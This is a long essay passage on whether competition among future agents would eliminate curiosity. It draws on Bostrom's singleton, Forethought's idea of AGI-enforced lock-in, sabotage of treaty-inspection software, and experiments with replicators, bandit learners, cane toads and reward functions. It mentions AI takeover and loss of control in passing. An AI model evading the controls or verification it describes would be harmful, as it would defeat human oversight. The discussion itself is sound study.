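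The subsidy would also give the expander a reason to fake curiosity by running cheap, pointless surveys. Selection would then favour whatever the tax inspectors mistook for curiosity, and terminal curiosity could disappear while the surveys continued. To prevent this, inspectors would need to examine an agent's motives directly, much as the auditing firms Bostrom imagines would verify an agent's abilities.

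### Why a local power would be outgrown

A single country or colony could introduce the same tax, but Bostrom argues that selection would then resume between powers. In the example with equal holdings, everyone's holdings in the taxed region grow by a factor of 1.95 each round, while those in a neighbouring untaxed region of expanders double. If the two regions start equal, the untaxed one is ten times larger after about 91 rounds, or three months for digital minds that double in number every day.

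Bostrom expects that a taxed region which foresaw this result would cut back on eudaemonic activities before any rival overran it.

Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside competitors to punish it for choosing something other than maximum growth. He adds that if eudaemonic agents survived an open war by joining a winning alliance that nobody could leave, the alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and that forming one beforehand would avoid the war. A singleton would still have to prevent challenges from within. For this he suggests separate tax codes for eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, perhaps with a ban on creating the most dangerous ones.

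A singleton need not interfere much in its inhabitants' lives. Bostrom thinks that better surveillance or lie detection could make one easier to form, and that the long trend of history is towards larger political units. But he also says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

A civilization that restrained itself might not be free of competitors forever. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem returns each time civilizations from different planets meet. Carlsmith accepts that such a civilization would lose to fully grown alien locusts or get drawn into a wasteful arms race with them. But he guesses that life is so rare that there may be no aliens within reach.

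### Three ways to avoid a future nobody chose

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and a chosen future can include plenty of competition, for instance between firms in a market that a government deliberately created. Assadi names three conditions, any of which might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Bostrom's singleton could take either of the first two forms, since he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton.

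The historical evidence about world government is mixed. Assadi notes that the largest units of organization have grown from single cells to superpowers, but that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Conquest might change that. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. Yet even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life.

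Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Powers in space might similarly divide up the stars, provided each could check that the others kept the agreement.

Assadi considers "treaty bots", which rivals would build together to enforce their agreements, and describes a programming contest that shows how one side might sabotage them. Contestants in 2015 had to write innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads under an imaginary treaty. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid such problems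 by showing one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because a large neural network may be no easier for an AI to understand than a brain is for us.

If defence were easier than attack, agents would not need to agree to limit competition. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because, for a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach them. A surveyor in an equally safe star system could ignore its rivals, though it is disputed whether space favours defenders.

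Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound. Let $G$ stand for a world government, $C$ for strong coordination and $D$ for a strong defensive advantage. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are missing, then

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no } G)\,P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G)\,P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G \text{ or } C)$$

With made-up values of 60%, 70% and 50%, the probability is at least 21%. These values assume that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose control to AI. If there is a 20% chance that one of these happens, the bound falls to about 17%.

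The probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. It could also be lower, if competition does not always win when the three conditions are missing. Assadi does not defend any particular numbers, but argues that dismissing an evolutionary future requires being very confident that at least one condition will hold.

The bound is not an estimate of the chance that curiosity disappears. If Millidge is right that competition can produce curiosity, some evolutionary futures would contain plenty of it. A world government could also choose a future without any curiosity.

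Assadi also argues that the strongest reason to fear an evolutionary future is that competition has often overridden people's choices. Assadi sees this as equally a reason to doubt that a choice to stop competition would succeed.

### Whether AI could keep a rule in force

A government that protected curiosity for a century and then stopped would have achieved little. Governments have always changed, partly because rulers die and their successors disagree with them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all human work, could remove these causes.

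Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarizes how such limits might be enforced. A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it. It then puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds all its police and military machines to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident can destroy them all. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. The essay compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if they understood AI well enough to verify each other's machines.

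Reloading the original AGI partly solves the problem the patient surveyor faced, that instructions can change in meaning even when they are perfectly preserved. But the original can only judge what it understands. If the constitution protects curious agents, and after a million years most agents are merged minds of a kind its writers never imagined, the original may not know whether the protection applies to them. The method also assumes that engineers can give an AGI the goal they intend. If an AGI's goals are mixed up with everything else it knows, engineers may not be able to hold those goals fixed while it keeps learning.

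The method could be imperfect at first. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure itself for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Whether the government lasts depends on how fast its control improves. If every stage has a 10% chance of failure, the government has about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and is almost certain to fall eventually. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

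Bostrom proposes something similar for colonies too distant to supervise. A singleton would send out only colonizers that had a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including a law to pass that desire on to their descendants. The colonizers would have to check their copies more strictly as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could delay widespread colonization until it had the technology for this.

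Forethought lists other ways values could become permanent. Rulers might stop dying, or design a population that agreed with them, and individuals might edit their own minds so that no evidence could change a belief. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of the same argument, objects that editing minds and designing new ones would make the world less stable. That seems right if everyone is free to use these technologies. They would favour stability mainly if one power controlled their use, or if most people chose to fix their existing values.

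The essay estimates that the variance in how good the future could be will fall by only about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### What control could cost

The same methods could keep a tyranny in power. Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a totalitarian world government would be unusually stable because its elites would have no freer country to compare it with. Such a government could also let science stagnate without falling behind a rival.

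Stagnation of this kind would be worse for exploration than a race between locusts, who would at least do research for as long as it helped them win. A singleton has no rival to force it to explore, so if its rulers did not care about discovery, all research could end, including useful research.

Rulers without opponents might also think less about what they want. Forethought argues that moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views, which a dictator never has to do. It also cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances because older scientists die and a new generation takes over. If he was right, a world of immortal experts, or of successors designed to share their opinions, could keep wanting to learn but learn very little.

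Carlsmith shares the fear of tyranny and adds less dramatic dangers, such as incompetence, sameness and the laziness of guilds and monopolies that keep newcomers out. He compares a regime that destroys possible rivals early to Cronus, the Greek god who swallowed his children so that they could not overthrow him. He warns that people who call for control tend to imagine their favourite version of it and may get a different one. He is also not sure that anyone could stop competition, because selection acts at many levels. A singleton that limited copying would still face competition between the offices of its own government. He still favours limits on locusts.

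Hanson objects that a world government that shielded our culture's values from competition would preserve mistakes. He thinks these values have been changing fast, with too little competition to weed out harmful changes. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak governance may be a big reason why past societies competed so much, and so why their cultures adapted. Stronger governance could let cultures drift further into dysfunction. Hanson cannot think of a more promising cure for cultural drift than competent governance, but he fears that most societies would use it for something else.

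Hanson advises anyone who wants to preserve open inquiry to combine it with practices that help a society compete. A surveyor might pay for its studies by selling maps, for example. This protects curiosity only while the studies are hard to separate from the mapmaking, because a rival that sold equally good maps and skipped the studies would have lower costs. Hanson also treats a value that makes a culture less competitive as a mistake, but someone who values curiosity for its own sake can reject that standard. His point about drift is harder to dismiss, because a government founded to protect curiosity might be protecting something quite different under the same name a thousand years later.

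### Room for experiments

An agent that valued old friendships or familiar music could be content under strict rules, but a curious agent wants to try things whose results nobody can predict. A government trying to prevent selection has most reason to fear those experiments. Surveying planets is mostly harmless, but a curious agent might also want to design a new kind of mind, give itself a new sense, or let a population of self-copying machines evolve to see what they become, and any of these could produce an expander.

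Bostrom answers that a singleton would not have to prohibit novelty, because it could intervene later if something went wrong. This only works if the singleton notices the problem in time. Suppose a failed experiment releases expanders that start with a billionth of the singleton's resources and double every year. After 10 years they have about a millionth as much as the singleton, which should be able to stop them easily, but after 30 years they have caught up with it.

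Distance makes this harder. A rogue colony that began with as much power as humanity uses today and doubled it every year would control its star's entire energy output after 44 years, before a government 50 light years away had heard of the colony. Enforcers would have to live near the experimenters, and Bostrom's law-abiding colonizers might do that job. Where there were none, the singleton would have to choose between banning risky experiments and accepting the danger.

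Some mistakes leave no chance to intervene. Nobody could undo an experiment that set off vacuum decay, and a government could not easily make everyone forget a published recipe for a devastating weapon. The government would have to forbid such work in advance, and it would need to do some dangerous research itself to know what to forbid. It might let a curious agent take part under supervision, or the agent might never learn that the research existed.

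The conflict could ease with time. Forethought points out that once a society has discovered essentially everything it can, no new invention will upset it. A singleton could then relax its rules at less risk, but an agent that longed to invent something new would have essentially nothing left to invent. The surveyor could still make discoveries, because complete knowledge of technology would not tell it how life began on a planet that nobody had visited.

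## Whether rivalry rewards explorers: evidence from replicators, learners and animals

The arguments so far rely mostly on invented numbers. Biologists, computer scientists and economists have studied real and simulated contests in which exploring can help or hurt a contestant. None of these studies measures terminal curiosity, and many of the contestants have no desires. But they show when rivalry rewards finding things out, and so how much of the surveyor's exploring might return at least the resources it uses.

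### What copying strips away

The simplest competitor is the viral RNA that Sotala uses as a warning. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) gave RNA from a virus that infects bacteria the enzyme and building blocks it needed for copying. After 20 minutes they moved 8% of the mixture to a fresh tube. They made 74 such transfers, gradually cutting the wait to five minutes, which favoured the strands that finished copying first.

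After the fourth transfer, the tubes stopped producing RNA that could infect a bacterium. By the 74th, the strands had lost 83% of their length. The final variant made RNA 2.6 times as fast as the original and, because each copy was shorter, produced new copies about 15 times as fast. Sotala's figure of 220 units, close to the 218 in *Viruses and Evolution*, would mean a loss of about 95%, but the 1967 paper does not report a strand that short.

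The strands lost material selectively. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* explains that the final variant kept the sequence that the enzyme recognizes, whereas random fragments of the original RNA cannot complete the copying process. The contents of the tube also affected which strands did well. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) restricted one of the four building blocks until an earlier fast-copying variant made RNA at only a quarter of its normal rate. They then looked for strands that coped better with the shortage, and a new variant appeared after ten transfers.

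The tubes held nothing worth discovering, so the experiment cannot show what happens to exploration that is sometimes useful. The RNA also changed through copying errors, and *Protein engineering* attributes the RNA's rapid evolution to the enzyme's high mutation rate. Digital agents could avoid most copying errors.

Replicators in a richer environment did more than shrink. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and released it in Tierra. Its descendants competed for memory and processing time while random errors altered their code. Whenever memory was nearly full, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors.

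Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared. A single altered digit could make a program treat the middle of its code as the end, so that its offspring lacked the part that does the copying. These offspring, which Ray calls parasites, reproduced by running a neighbour's copying code, which Tierra's rules allowed. They outcompeted complete programs only while complete programs were common. When complete programs became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach and died, and the complete programs recovered.

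Some programs then evolved immunity. Others took over the parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. The smallest program to appear had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger.

Whether small programs won depended on how Ray shared out processing time. When every program got equal time per turn, the short ones finished copying sooner. In other runs he gave programs time in proportion to their length, which removed this advantage. Programs of around 80 instructions then dominated for a long time before programs of 400 to 800 suddenly replaced them. When the rules favoured large programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions.

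Parasites also seem to have preserved variety. Ray switched off mutation and started with programs of 20 different sizes. Eight sizes were left after 30 million instructions. When he added one kind of parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite's, were left after 35 million. This is only one comparison, but it fits Millidge's point that specialized enemies can stop a common type from replacing all the others.

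*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used a later simulation called Avida. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could only copy itself. Depending on the conditions, a program that evolved the ability to perform certain logical operations received extra processing time, which made it run twice as fast for the easiest operation and 32 times as fast for the hardest. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and reports where they match.

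| Operations that earned extra time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, including EQU | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU could receive the same reward for it as the others, and they produced more variants, about 21 million each on average compared with 12 million. They did not evolve EQU because selection did not preserve any of the simpler abilities from which the other populations built it. Evolving EQU required enough simpler operations, but no particular one.

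In three of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU depended on a mutation that had been harmful one step earlier. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced most closely, such a mutation cut its carriers' fitness by more than half. The next mutation in the same line produced EQU, which would not have worked without the harmful one.

Some research resembles the EQU-only environment. If a discovery takes ten years and no intermediate result has any use, agents that must show a profit every year will not make the discovery. A surveyor that enjoys the intermediate answers might. But Avida's programs search blindly, whereas an expander might foresee the discovery's value and commit resources to the whole project.

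Competitors can also create new problems for each other to solve. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* uses Avida to argue that populations evolving in response to one another become more complex and better able to evolve further. Even a simple environment can allow novelty. Lenski has also run a long experiment with bacteria in flasks, and its website, The LTEE, describes his surprise that they evolved new ways of living there. In some flasks, different lineages began to coexist.

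### Explorers and copiers

A learning agent can acquire new behaviour without a mutation, either by trying something new or by copying another agent that already has. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) describes a competition to find out which works better, with a €10,000 prize for the best learning strategy in a simulated world.

Each simulation had 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours with different payoffs. Each round, an agent could try a behaviour it did not know, watch what another agent was doing, or perform a behaviour it already knew, which was the only way to earn anything. Each payoff had a fixed chance of changing each round, so knowledge went out of date. Agents had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and those that had earned more were more likely to leave offspring, which usually inherited their strategy.

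The organizers received 104 entries. The winner, Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap's strategy discountmachine, hardly ever tried anything new itself. When the organizers altered it so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last of the ten finalists. When they ran the two versions against each other, the altered one could establish itself only if each payoff had at least a 50% chance of changing in every round.

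Copying won even though innovating took no longer and 53% of attempts to copy in the first stage taught the copier nothing new. It worked because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. Suppose the average payoff of a random behaviour is 1, with payoffs distributed as in the tournament. An agent that performs the best of five behaviours it knows gets about 2.3 on average. Copying that agent gives the benefit of five discoveries in one move, compared with an expected payoff of only 1 from innovating.

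The winner also allowed for the age of its information. If it had learned $i$ rounds ago that a behaviour paid $w$, it estimated the present payoff as

$$w_{\text{now}} = w(1-p)^i + \bar{w}\left(1-(1-p)^i\right)$$

where $p$ is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any round and $\bar{w}$ is the average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose a behaviour paid 10 twenty rounds ago and the average is 1. If payoffs change 1% of the time, the estimate is still about 8.4. If they change 10% of the time, it falls to about 2.1, and the agent has more reason to look for something better.

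The best strategies spent most rounds earning and learned mainly when their payoffs dropped, which usually meant that the world had changed. Strategies that sometimes spent many rounds learning before they earned anything did badly. This counts against the surveyor, whose interest in a planet does not depend on whether its own income has fallen.

Copiers depended on others for new information. Strategies that won the tournament tended to produce poorer populations when everyone used them. When all the finalists competed together, agents earned less on average than they did in populations that used only one of some lower-ranked strategies. Rendell and colleagues describe this as a parasitic effect. A population that mixed innovating with copying could be richer than a population of copiers and still lose to invading copiers.

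New behaviours could enter a population of pure copiers through copying errors. Under the standard conditions, an agent that watched another had a 5% chance of picking up a random behaviour instead. When the organizers removed these errors, populations that relied entirely on copying could not keep their earnings high. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues report in a follow-up, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (2011), that without such errors, more copying was associated with lower average fitness. The winning strategy still came first in a mixed population without errors, because agents using other strategies discovered new behaviours.

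Copying errors may not replace explorers among digital agents. If machines can imitate one another perfectly, a population that only copies gets no new behaviours by accident. Some members would have to explore deliberately for the population to learn anything new.

But exploration can be a public good. Suppose a study uses the resources for one probe and leads to a better engine, which is worth 0.4 probes to each of ten agents. If all the others can copy the engine, the ten together gain four probes' worth, but the agent that did the study loses 0.6, so each would rather let someone else do it. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes economic models in which agents who can see each other's findings explore less than would be best for the group. Experiments with people have given mixed results, although several found less exploration in groups.

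An agent can keep the benefits of some discoveries for itself. If it finds ore, it can mine the deposit before rivals arrive, and they cannot then use the same ore. A better engine design is closer to a public good, because every agent that sees it can use it, and one agent's use leaves it available to the others. Rivalry therefore gives an agent more reason to prospect for itself than to do basic research that benefits everyone.

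People also copy heavily when they can see each other's work. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* analyses contests in which programmers could reuse code from earlier entries. Only 3.8% of entries had at least half their lines new, and half of all entries closely resembled the current leader. This much copying makes a large change risky for anyone who wants lasting credit for it, since others can copy it, add a small improvement and overtake.

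In laboratory experiments, though, several research groups have found that people copy others too little to maximise their earnings, as *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports. Some participants may enjoy finding things out for themselves, but they may also distrust other people's judgement, so the result is at best weak evidence of terminal curiosity.

### Firms that learn from their customers

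Exploration can be risky even when rivals cannot see the results. Computer scientists study this risk with bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player faces several machines with unknown chances of paying out and can pull one lever at a time. Pulling the lever that looks best earns more now, but trying another might reveal a better one. A greedy algorithm always pulls the lever that looks best so far and never tries another just to learn about it.

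In *Competing Bandits*, Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2017) asked what happens when two firms face the same bandit problem and compete for users. A search engine, for example, can test a new way of ranking pages only on people who use it. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) combined proofs with simulations in a longer paper, also called *Competing Bandits*. Each firm commits to an algorithm beforehand and wants as many users as possible. Users then arrive one at a time and choose a firm. The firm picks an option, the user has a good or bad experience, and only that firm learns the result.

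An example shows why exploring can be fatal. Suppose option A satisfies 60% of users. Option B is new and equally likely to satisfy 90% or 10%, an average of 50%. A greedy firm always offers A. An exploring firm tries B on its first ten users, which is almost certainly enough to tell how good it is, and then offers whichever is better. From then on it can expect to satisfy 75% of users, the average of 90% and 60%.

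It may never get that far. If users know both algorithms and always choose the firm that offers them the better chance, the first user chooses the greedy firm's 60% over the exploring firm's 50%. The exploring firm learns nothing, so every later user makes the same choice. Aridor and colleagues prove that under this rule a firm can do no better than be greedy, whatever its rival does, and that in the only equilibrium both firms are greedy.

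The result changes if some users don't compare the firms. Suppose 10% choose at random, so that the exploring firm gets one user in 20 even while it looks worse. It finishes its ten trials after about 200 users have arrived, and can then attract everyone who does compare. Aridor and colleagues prove more generally that, when some users choose at random, a sufficiently better algorithm eventually wins all those who compare.

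Regret, the gap between what the best option would give a user and what the user gets, is the measure used to compare algorithms. If one firm's regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the other's like $1/\sqrt[3]{n}$, where $n$ is the number of users served, then after a million users the gaps are about 0.001 and 0.01. The first firm is far enough ahead to win, but a smaller lead may not be enough. A firm can take a rival's exploring algorithm, make a greedy choice for some of its users, and look slightly better at every stage. It learns more slowly than the rival but still attracts more users.

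Moderate competition therefore encourages exploration most. If users abandon a firm over any slight disadvantage, it cannot explore without losing them. If they choose at random, it gets half of them whatever it does and has no reason to improve. Between these extremes, exploring can help a firm attract users. Economists have found similar patterns in research and development, and Aridor and colleagues trace the idea back to a 1942 book by the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

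In the simulations, users judged firms by the average experience of recent customers. When users always chose the firm with the better reputation, the greedy algorithm often won. The first firm to enter the market had reason to use a more advanced exploring algorithm, while a latecomer often did better with the greedy one. A small head start in data could grow into a large difference in market share. A surveyor that reached a region first might similarly have time to explore before anyone could punish it for falling behind.

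The paper also notes that a monopolist would choose the best exploring algorithm if it shared its users' interests, and would learn faster than two firms that divided the same users between them. This supports the hope that a singleton would protect discovery, provided it too shared its users' interests.

In these simple models, firms do not compete on price or adjust their algorithms in response to one another, and users do not plan ahead. Unlike a search engine, the surveyor can study a planet without first attracting customers. But if it has to borrow resources or find allies, a short period of poor results could leave it unable to finish its studies.

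Rivals may explore less even if they have no customers to lose. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (2019) proves that two players who care only about doing better than each other, and who can learn from each other's choices, explore less than a single player would. This result would apply to two expanders that each wanted only to be larger than the other, but less to a surveyor that wanted answers regardless of its rank.

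### At the front of an invasion

The cane toad's spread across Australia resembles the race Hanson describes, in which the fastest colonists lead the wave. In 1935, people shipped 101 toads from Hawai'i to northeastern Australia and released thousands of their young along the Queensland coast, according to *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations*. The toads have since spread through much of tropical Australia.

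Researchers measure how fast cane toads disperse by attaching a radio transmitter to a toad's waist and recording the distance between its daytime shelters on successive days. In long-settled populations, this distance is usually short. *Toads on Lava* reports that Hawaiian toads travelled about 115 metres a night but ended up only 11 metres from where they started. At two sites in coastal Queensland, the average daily displacement was 17 and 20 metres. Toads at Australia's western invasion front move much farther. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* traces this increase through the toads' spread around the world.

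Natural selection may not be the only reason toads at the front are fast. They are there because they and their ancestors moved quickly, and they mostly breed with one another. Their offspring tend to be fast too, even if fast toads leave no more young than slow ones, an effect biologists call spatial sorting. Hanson's colonists don't need mates, but distance sorts them in a similar way, because slow lineages fall behind no matter how many colonies they start.

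Toads at the front also explore more and take more risks than toads from long-settled areas, according to *Is the behavioural divergence between range-core and range-edge populations of cane toads*. Many of the physical changes that help them disperse reappear in offspring raised under identical conditions, which suggests that those changes are partly hereditary.

Showing that expansion caused the boldness is harder. *Behavioural divergence during biological invasions* (Gruber, Brown and colleagues, 2018) points out that the climate changes along the same route, from the wet tropics of Queensland to the seasonally dry northwest. A dry climate could affect how toads behave as they grow up, or favour bold toads through natural selection, even if the population had never expanded.

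The toads still give some hope that exploration would survive at a frontier, because a toad that investigates unfamiliar ground also moves forward. But the surveyor usually has to choose between studying a planet and launching another probe. Selection at the front could strongly favour curiosity about what lies ahead while removing curiosity about places the colonists have already reached.

### When exploring pays

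A simple model combines the influences at work in these contests. In each round one behaviour is right and earns 1. With probability $p$ the world changes before the next round, and everything that agents knew becomes wrong. Explorers always find the right behaviour but use up $c$ in doing so. Copiers use up nothing and imitate a random agent from the previous round. If copiers earn more, they spread, but then fewer agents have up-to-date knowledge to copy. The two types earn the same when the share of explorers is

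$$x = \frac{p(1-c)}{c(1-p)}$$

provided that $p$ is less than $c$. Otherwise copying never pays and everyone explores.

| Chance of change each round | Explorers if exploring uses 10% of the prize | If it uses 30% | If it uses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 47% | 12% | 5% |
| 20% | 100% | 58% | 25% |

Explorers never disappear in this model as long as the world keeps changing, but they can become very rare in a stable one. That is a problem for curiosity if, as Hanson expects, technology eventually stops improving. The model also shows why copying need not raise anyone's payoff: once the shares of explorers and copiers settle, every agent gets $1-c$, the same as if they had all explored. Innovators did worse in the tournament than the table suggests, partly because its copiers chose when to learn and sometimes found new behaviours by mistake.

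Rivalry can guarantee that some agents explore, but those agents need not value curiosity for its own sake. An expanding agent could fill the explorers' role by investigating only what was likely to be useful.

Secrecy would increase the number of explorers. Suppose the world has a 5% chance of changing each round and exploring uses up 30% of the prize. If copiers can see only what others did five rounds ago, the share of explorers rises from 12% to 68%. With a delay of seven rounds, copying no longer gives any advantage. In space, distance would impose such delays, since a rival 50 light years away cannot learn of a discovery for at least 50 years. Agents in the same data centre would have to rely on encryption or enforceable patents to delay copying.

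The model leaves out the damage that a failed experiment can do. Suppose an experiment is equally likely to triple an agent's resources or destroy 80% of them, while ordinary growth multiplies them by 1.5. On average, the experiment multiplies resources by 1.6, slightly more than ordinary growth. But an agent that repeatedly stakes everything on such experiments will typically fail about as often as it succeeds, and each pair of one success and one failure leaves it with 60% of what it had (3 × 0.2 = 0.6).

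A large family of copies can avoid this. If its members run separate experiments and share their resources equally after each round, good and bad results nearly balance out. The family then grows by a factor of close to 1.6 per round and outgrows a family that never experiments. The advantage disappears if all the copies try the same thing, because they then succeed or fail together.

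## Whether selection makes curiosity an end in itself

Competition that rewards exploring does not necessarily produce winners that value exploring for its own sake, but evolution seems to have produced animals that do. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

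The psychologist Clark Hull thought that animals are born wanting only such things as food, sex and relief from pain, and learn to want whatever has led to these before. On this theory, a rat would explore because exploring had once brought it food. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) explains why most psychologists rejected the theory. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it leads to anything. The desire to explore also persists when exploring brings no such reward, whereas a learned desire would fade. Evolution therefore seems to have made the desire innate. It is less clear why an animal with this desire would leave more offspring than one that wanted only food, safety and offspring.

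### A search for the best desires

Singh and colleagues studied this puzzle with simulated agents that learn by reinforcement. Such an agent receives a number, called a reward, at each step and learns to behave in ways that earn as much of it as possible. The rule that sets this number, the reward function, therefore determines what the agent pursues as an end. Fitness is a separate number, such as how many meals the agent eats in its life. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest fitness on average:

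$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,M\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $A$ is the agent's learning program and $R_A$ is the set of reward functions it can use. $M$ is a world drawn at random from a range of possible worlds $P$, $h$ is everything that happens to the agent during its life there, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life. In effect, the researchers test the same learner with many reward functions in many worlds and keep the reward functions that lead to the highest fitness.

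One reward function in the set rewards only fitness, so the optimal one must do at least as well. If another function does better than the fitness-only one, selection favours agents that want something besides fitness.

In the boxes experiment, each world was a six-by-six grid with barriers, and two of its corners held boxes. A closed box contained food. An agent that opened it had one step to eat the food before it escaped, and the empty box then had a 10% chance of closing at each step. In one version, agents lived for 10,000 steps and could find food throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food during the first half.

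Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions that depended on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. The best ones rewarded eating but also favoured opening boxes. When food was always available, a hungry agent gained 0.1 or 0.2 points while a box was half open and lost a little at other times. When food came late, the agent lost 0.01 points while a box was half open and usually 0.05 otherwise. It therefore spent the first half of its life playing with empty boxes, and had learned how to reach them by the time food appeared.

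The agent with the best purely fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed. The more playful agent ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate more. Running back and forth worked partly because Singh and colleagues had chosen the 10% figure so that walking to the other box usually took less time than waiting. Some reward functions produced even more play, but those agents opened boxes without stopping to eat.

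A second experiment produced something closer to curiosity. Three dead-end corridors each had a place where a worm could appear, and the agent could see the worm only when it was on the same square. After the agent ate a worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The agent planned from a model of its world, but the model had no memory of which corridors it had just checked. Singh and colleagues searched for the best weights in a reward function with two parts, and found

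$$r = 0.147\,s + 0.989\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $s$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after ten steps earned about 0.89 points, six times as much as a meal. Agents with this reward ate an average of 409 worms in 10,000 steps. Agents that moved at random ate 61, and those that wanted only to eat got stuck and averaged about one.

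These agents have terminal curiosity in the formal sense. They visit a neglected corridor because their reward function rewards the visit itself, not because they have worked out that it might lead to a worm. Singh and colleagues add that even hunger is only a stand-in for reproductive success, so curiosity and hunger differ in how directly they contribute to fitness.

The researchers supplied the term for neglected actions, and the search only set its weight. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a system that learned its reward function across many lifetimes. A reward for seeking information emerged there too, but only when the information was useful for the agents' tasks.

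### Drives that make up for limits

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tests why such rewards help. Sorg and his colleagues reran the worm experiment for 200,000 steps and added an agent that tracked which corridors it had checked since its last meal.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Wants only to eat, no record of corridors checked | about 0.01 |
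| Moves at random | 6 |
| Wants mainly to repeat neglected actions, no record | 75 |
| Wants only to eat, keeps a record and plans with it | 115 |

Curiosity therefore substituted for memory, but less effectively. If agents could exchange food for computing, the agent with the record would have to give up about 35% of its worms for the extra memory and planning before the curious agent did as well.

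A limit on foresight had a similar effect. In another version, agents could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and some meals required planning eight steps ahead. The same kind of curiosity helped agents with intermediate foresight, sometimes as much as planning two steps further would have. It did not help agents that could plan eight steps ahead, because they already behaved as well as possible. Sorg (2011) concludes more generally in his dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal, and that the possible gain shrinks as the limits loosen.

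Short lives are another reason selection can favour curiosity as an end in itself. Singh and colleagues note that an agent with enough time, a suitable learning method and an unchanging world could learn the best behaviour from a simple fitness-based reward. But it would go hungry while learning, which would lower its fitness over its whole life. This reason may be weaker for digital agents, since a copy can start with everything the original learned, but it would still apply whenever they reached a place unlike any they knew.

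Desires that compensate for an agent's limits need not include a love of mysteries. Sorg and colleagues built a world with a dark room in which the agent could not tell two squares apart. An agent that wanted only to eat kept going in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward function penalized visits to places where the agent's predictions kept failing, so the agent learned to walk around the room and ate more than six times as much. Sorg compares this penalty to anxiety. The reward function also included a small bonus for unfamiliar actions, which faded as the agent gained experience. Selection in this world would favour agents that avoided the room over agents that wanted to find out what was wrong with it.

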